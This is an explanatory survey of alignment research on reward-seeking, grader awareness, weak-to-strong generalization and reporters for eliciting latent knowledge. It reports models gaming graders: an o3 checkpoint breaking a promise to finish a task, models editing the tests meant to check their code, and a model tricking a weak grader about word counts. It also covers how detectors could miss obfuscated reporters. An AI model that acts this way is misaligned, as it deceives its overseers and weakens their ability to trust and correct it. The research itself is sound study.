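Teaching a model only about the grader isn't enough, because a model that learns that graders reward comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership started writing comprehensions after learning that European Union law required them, because it reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law.

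The researchers therefore teach each model about two parties with opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* prefers some feature *f* and that an opposing party *D*, such as users, prefers the alternative, ¬*f*. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature, the *grader gap*, as the team calls it in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is

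*R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers ¬*f*) − *R*(*G* prefers ¬*f*, *D* prefers *f*).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%. The gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap near zero. To combine results across features and tests, the researchers convert the rates to log odds before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

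### How the gap grew during training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. They came from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues set up conflicts between all six pairs of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of pair, direction of conflict and one of three style features.

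Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor widened from the early to the late checkpoints against all three opponents. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on a set of longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. The researchers examined several alternative explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the increase. One was that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, which would amplify any preference they already had.

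They then replaced coding style with honesty. In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

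| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Someone who saw only those results would think the model was fairly honest. A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to regulators, also showed a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

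Fine-tuning on either set of documents also had the side effect of lowering the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its earlier level, probably because all the documents discuss honesty and so make it more salient. The comparison between the two copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

To check that the gap measures what it should, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and applied the method to each. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three tests, it did so for two of them, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The original model already favored the grader, and the training to please users had the weakest effect.

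A second check used models that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained independently. These models had learned *reward hacking*, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. They edited the tests that were supposed to check their code. On the comprehension feature, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the reward-hacking version. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately formed the impression that the training had affected gpt-oss-120b more than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

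This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behavior depend on its beliefs about a grader, though the evidence that this dependence grows during training comes from a single run. The tasks were mostly short, and the models didn't always recall the documents while doing them. The researchers also had to adjust the fine-tuning a good deal before it worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean that it ignores graders or that it didn't absorb the documents.

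### Grader awareness inside a Claude model

Changing a model's belief shows what the model would do if it held the new belief. Researchers can also leave its beliefs unchanged and look for *grader awareness*, signs that the model treats its output as graded and considers what the grader rewards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, describes such a study of coding tasks used in training.

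Anthropic's researchers turned the model's activations into descriptions in words at 50 random points in the text it wrote during each task. A Claude model then checked the descriptions for references to grading. A second check used the surrounding text and the nature of the task to sort the cases into *nominal* awareness, in which the model merely registers that a grader exists, and *exploitative* awareness, in which it considers how the grader will interpret its actions. Most cases were nominal, and the model almost never mentioned the grader in its written text.

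Both kinds were considerably more common in training tasks that Anthropic classed as high-risk, meaning that a model might raise its score by exploiting a language-model grader. Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in these tasks.

The verbal descriptions can be wrong, so the researchers compared them with probes built from pairs of phrases, such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and a longer version stating that the code will be graded. The difference between the activations for the two phrases gives a direction for grader awareness. In the high-risk tasks, activations lay further along these directions in the transcripts that the first method had flagged. A third method, which breaks activations into many features, found nothing usable, perhaps because grader awareness is too complex to be a single feature.

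Awareness increased over training in the high-risk tasks, and nominal awareness increased more than exploitative awareness. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also flagged more cases as training went on, but it flagged far fewer than the activation readings did.

When steered away from grader awareness, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or announced that it was following the user's instructions. It also earned less of the reward that graders gave for behavior. The substance of its code seemed largely unchanged, although the researchers did not measure that. The effects of grader awareness that they found were thus mostly stylistic.

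Grader awareness was low in records of the model's use inside Anthropic. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. So the habits must also depend on other features of the training prompts.

These results come from a version of Mythos 5 that differs in important ways from the released one, and Anthropic cautions that results for the final model could have been significantly different. The study also didn't directly test whether grader awareness makes a model more inclined to exploit tasks in general. That would require steering the model toward awareness and checking whether exploitation increases.

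### What a grader rewards and what a person believes

A grader's liking for comprehensions is much simpler to learn than what an engineer would conclude from a program, because it is a single fact that the model can act on in every program, whatever the grader has seen. When the grader is a set of software tests, it has no beliefs to predict. Claude's habit of saying that it had followed instructions could likewise please a grader whether or not the grader had spotted the bugs.

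An example from Friedl and colleagues shows what is missing. An AI answers questions about the weather using reports from a station whose wind gauge has jammed and always reads "no wind". If the evaluator checks its answers against a second station, the AI should ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from its other measurements. Now suppose instead that the evaluator sees only the jammed gauge and doesn't know it is broken. On a stormy day, the evaluator will then reward the answer "no wind". To find that answer, the AI has to know which gauge the evaluator reads and whether the evaluator trusts it, not just that the evaluator rewards accuracy.

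Reward-seeking is therefore strong evidence that a model's picture of the judge can influence its answer, but weak evidence about what else is needed to predict a labeler. Agreeing with users doesn't imply sensitivity to a grader either, since models stuck to a user's wrong opinion roughly as often when only a private grader would see the answer.

The contrastive method could be extended to people's beliefs. One copy of a model would be trained on documents in which the reviewers of its code read only the program's summary, and another on documents in which they run the program on unusual inputs. In both sets, the reviewers would sincerely want to approve only correct code. Researchers would then ask each copy whether particular programs are correct. If the first copy started approving exactly those programs whose bugs don't show in the summary, it would have worked out what the reviewers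 would miss.

A model can be dishonest without being able to predict what people believe. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promises because it had learned that finishing the task was rewarded. This behavior fits Christiano's instrumental policy but not the narrower human simulator, so a test for one could miss the other.

### Copying a supervisor's errors

In the weak-to-strong experiments of 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned large models on the labels of smaller ones, partly to find out whether the large models would become simulators of their supervisors. They measured success as the *performance gap recovered*:

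(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the large model reaches when it trains on correct labels. A score of 1 means the bad labels did no harm, and 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling on 22 standard language tasks.

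A student can outperform its supervisor and still copy most of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. The student agrees with it on 66 of those 70 and on 18 of the 30 it got wrong, so the student gets 66 + 12 = 78 right. If the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 40% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A model that reached the ceiling with a 10% error rate unrelated to the supervisor's errors would share only about 3 of the 30 mistakes. The recovered gap alone therefore doesn't show how much a student imitates, and researchers have to look separately at the questions the supervisor got wrong.

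Burns and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss that rewards a student for confident predictions, even when they contradict its supervisor. With this term, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered nearly 80% of the gap on the language tasks, mainly because it copied fewer of its supervisor's errors. In a few cases, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

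Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer, a task close to honesty training, where they recovered only a small share of the gap. Stopping training before they began to lose accuracy would have raised the share recovered by around 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks. But knowing when to stop requires correct labels, which developers don't have for the questions that matter most.

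Training a model on a supervisor's flawed labels can make the right answers easier to find in its activations, even if the model also learns to repeat the supervisor's errors. On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained with correct labels averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models that had trained on their supervisors' flawed labels. Models fine-tuned on correct labels reached 82%.

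Pretraining teaches models to imitate people, but it had not taught the students in these experiments to imitate their supervisors, so imitation may have been unusually easy to avoid. Burns and colleagues call this difference *imitation saliency*. They add that people may also make different kinds of errors than these supervisors did.

### Theories of why students do better

Later work has tried to explain when a student becomes more accurate than the labels it was trained on. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), most explanations assume one of three things: the student can represent more than its teacher, its training restricts it more strongly or in a different way, or training stops before it learns the teacher's errors.

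For honesty training, it matters which explanation is right. If students do better because training stops early, then more training on the same labels should make them copy more of the supervisor's mistakes, which fits the drop in accuracy Burns and colleagues saw. If students do better because they can't fit those mistakes, then a model that understands people well should benefit less, because it could fit the mistakes.

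A theory from 2024 takes the second view and attributes the student's advantage to its being unable to fit its weaker teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) objects that such theories are often abstract and usually don't show that ordinary training would produce the result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) drops several restrictive assumptions of earlier work and still finds that the student's expected gain depends on the *misfit*, the difference between its predictions and its teacher's. It also suggests that more confident students can do better, much as Burns and colleagues found with their extra loss term.

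Which errors a student can absorb may matter more than how many its supervisor makes. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) derives this for a simple mathematical model of a student that can take on only part of each supervisor's error. The best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another, and a method that weights supervisors by their raw errors can do arbitrarily worse than the best weighting.

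By the same reasoning, developers who choose human labelers for their accuracy could choose badly. A labeler who makes many random mistakes may do less harm than one who makes half as many, all because of a popular misconception.

### Alice, Bob and the truth

Burns and colleagues had little control over the mistakes their supervisors made. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) chose the mistakes themselves. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular systematic error when it contained the name Bob.

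In one of the 12 sets of questions, the model judges whether a sum is right. Bob accepts a result only if it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one, so he thinks that 27 + 35 is 72. In another set, the model judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts a second, and Bob decides by checking whether the second contains a word like "not" or "never". People who write such test questions often use negation for contradictions, so a careless labeler might well take this shortcut.

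The researchers trained eight small and mid-sized models on each set, for 96 "quirky" models in all. They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They scored the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes that had learned Bob's labels reached 0.53 on average, and probes for the truth in Alice's hard questions reached 0.87. The best kind of probe carried over from Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, about three quarters of the way from 0.53 to 0.87. When Bob's questions were no harder than the ones used for training, it recovered 89% of the difference.

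Most of these models therefore still represented the right answer internally when they gave Bob's wrong one. The truth was easiest to find in the middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. A human simulator built on a language model might also contain the honest answer without using it.

Bob is much easier to learn than a real labeler because his name is in the prompt, his errors follow one rule per subject, and the model sees thousands of examples. It can learn each rule without knowing why Bob makes the error. Although the errors are predictable and the models trained on them directly, they had trouble learning that Bob regards the largest city in a region as its capital, and that he accepts anyone with the right first name as the author of a book.

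### How far honesty training carries over

Some developers now train models for honesty directly, usually by asking a model about its own behavior. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to admit when it had just deceived someone, in answer to a follow-up question. Average honesty rose from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test that differed from the training. Three of these used models that the researchers had trained to lie about a particular fact. Honesty training on unrelated subjects made these models lie about that fact less.

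This may depend on which questions the training includes. In related work, Li and colleagues taught models to report hidden objectives, and found that training only on questions the model already answered honestly had almost no effect on other tests. If that holds more widely, training on the SmartVault's easy cases may do little to change either kind of reporter, since both answer those cases correctly from the start.

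Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried something similar by training a model to write "confessions", separate reports written after a task on whether it followed its instructions. Another language model scored these reports only for accuracy. Confessions improved somewhat on unfamiliar tests. But when the researchers examined incorrect confessions, they found no deliberate omissions before or after the training, so the model may have just become more thorough. It might also have learned what its judge counts as a good confession, although the final tests used a judge with different instructions, which makes this less likely.

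One of their experiments gave the model a real incentive to deceive. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each line, and it learned to trick a weak grader into accepting the wrong number. As the trick became more common in its answers, its confessions became more honest, until they reported nearly every violation. Rewarding honesty separately can therefore work even when the reward for the main task favors deception. In this case, however, the judge could tell whether the confessions were accurate, whereas a labeler who believed a false confession would reward it.

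Christiano originally asked whether honesty carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't. In 2023, Clymer and colleagues tested many shifts of this kind in reward models. The largest model they report on was Meta's LLaMA-30B, which is now very old. Training on one kind of question often carried over surprisingly well to harder questions, other languages and other skills. On these tests, the models got right 85% of the questions they were capable of answering correctly.

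On tests designed to expose the wrong lesson, the figure fell to 53%, about the same as guessing. A model that had learned to judge responses to everyday requests, such as one for a healthy grocery list, did badly on questions about common misconceptions. Its preferences fit the rule "choose what resembles text on the internet" better than the rule "choose the response that follows the instruction". A human simulator would fail in a similar way, since the internet is full of people's false beliefs. But the model could have picked up its preference for internet-like text in pretraining, without forming any picture of the people who supplied the labels.

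### Reporters that cannot model people

If the danger comes from a reporter that models its labelers, one might try to build a reporter that can't model them. Several people proposed this in early 2022, when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for ways to get an AI to report what it knows. *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. A proposal could win a prize if none of the counterexamples the center had already published defeated it.

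Calvin McCarter's entry, which received an honorable mention, proposes a reporter with "mind-blindness". Developers first train a separate model to predict how a person would answer a question and explain the answer. A detector then tries to infer that model's activations from the reporter's. The reporter must answer its training questions correctly while making those activations as hard as possible to infer. McCarter argued that a reporter might easily hide its knowledge of how a person would respond in its answers or weights, but that simulating a person on real inputs without leaving traces in its activations would be harder.

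The center groups this idea with others that look for similarities between a reporter and a known predictor of people. One variant measures how much a reporter would have to change before it predicted human behavior well. Any such test has to define "predicting people" differently from "answering well", because both give the same answers on questions that people get right. The test could use questions on which the labelers are unsure, or have the model predict how unsure they are.

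The counterexample is a *deliberately obfuscated human simulator*. Any reporter has a more complicated version that gives the same answers but whose workings are useless for anything else. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's knowledge, the obfuscated simulator may still be simpler than an honest reporter. It would then pass the test and be chosen over the honest one. The Alignment Research Center was looking for methods that work in every possible case, so the counterexample shows that the proposal can't guarantee an honest reporter. It doesn't show that ordinary training would find an obfuscated one.

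Another idea, which did win prizes, is to compress the predictor's information before it reaches the reporter. The compressed version should be enough to answer questions about the world but not to predict in detail what a person would believe. In the counterexample, the compressor simulates a person to determine which situations they would consider possible, then stores only which of these best fits the predictor's information. The compressed version therefore includes the person's errors. The center wasn't sure that such a compressor could run with a realistic amount of computation, and it acknowledged that compression does seem to make dishonest reporting harder.

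Pretraining has already taught current language models to separate a character's beliefs from the facts, so developers building reporters from these models would have to remove the ability rather than prevent it from developing. The parts of Qwen that track an outdated belief also track outdated photographs and copied lists in computer code, so suppressing them could damage skills that have nothing to do with minds. An honest reporter also needs to know what people mean by their words, and Hubinger expects much of that knowledge to be in the same model of people that a mimic would use.

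A detector that compares the reporter with a predictor of human beliefs can only be as good as that predictor. The models tested on reproducing schoolchildren's wrong answers seldom got them exactly right. If a reporter didn't resemble such a poor predictor, that would be only weak evidence that it wasn't answering from its picture of the judge.

Mind-blindness would also miss partial prediction. A reporter could copy engineers' mistakes by relying on a crude cue, such as the length of the code, and a detector that looks for a simulated mind would miss this.

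Looking for the truth in the network may be more promising than looking for the simulated person. Mallen and colleagues fitted an anomaly detector to activations from Alice's easy questions and none from Bob's. At its best, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. The detector only had to pick up differences from how the model worked when its answers were reliable, so it needed no theory of Bob's errors. However, the researchers had introduced the errors themselves, and every prompt with errors named Bob instead of Alice.

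Such measurements are also easier to trust when training doesn't depend on them. Anthropic made no changes to its training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness, so training didn't directly reward the model for hiding that awareness from the probes. A mind-blind reporter, by contrast, is trained against its detector from the start, so a low reading could mean either that the reporter doesn't model people or that it has learned to model them in a way the detector misses.
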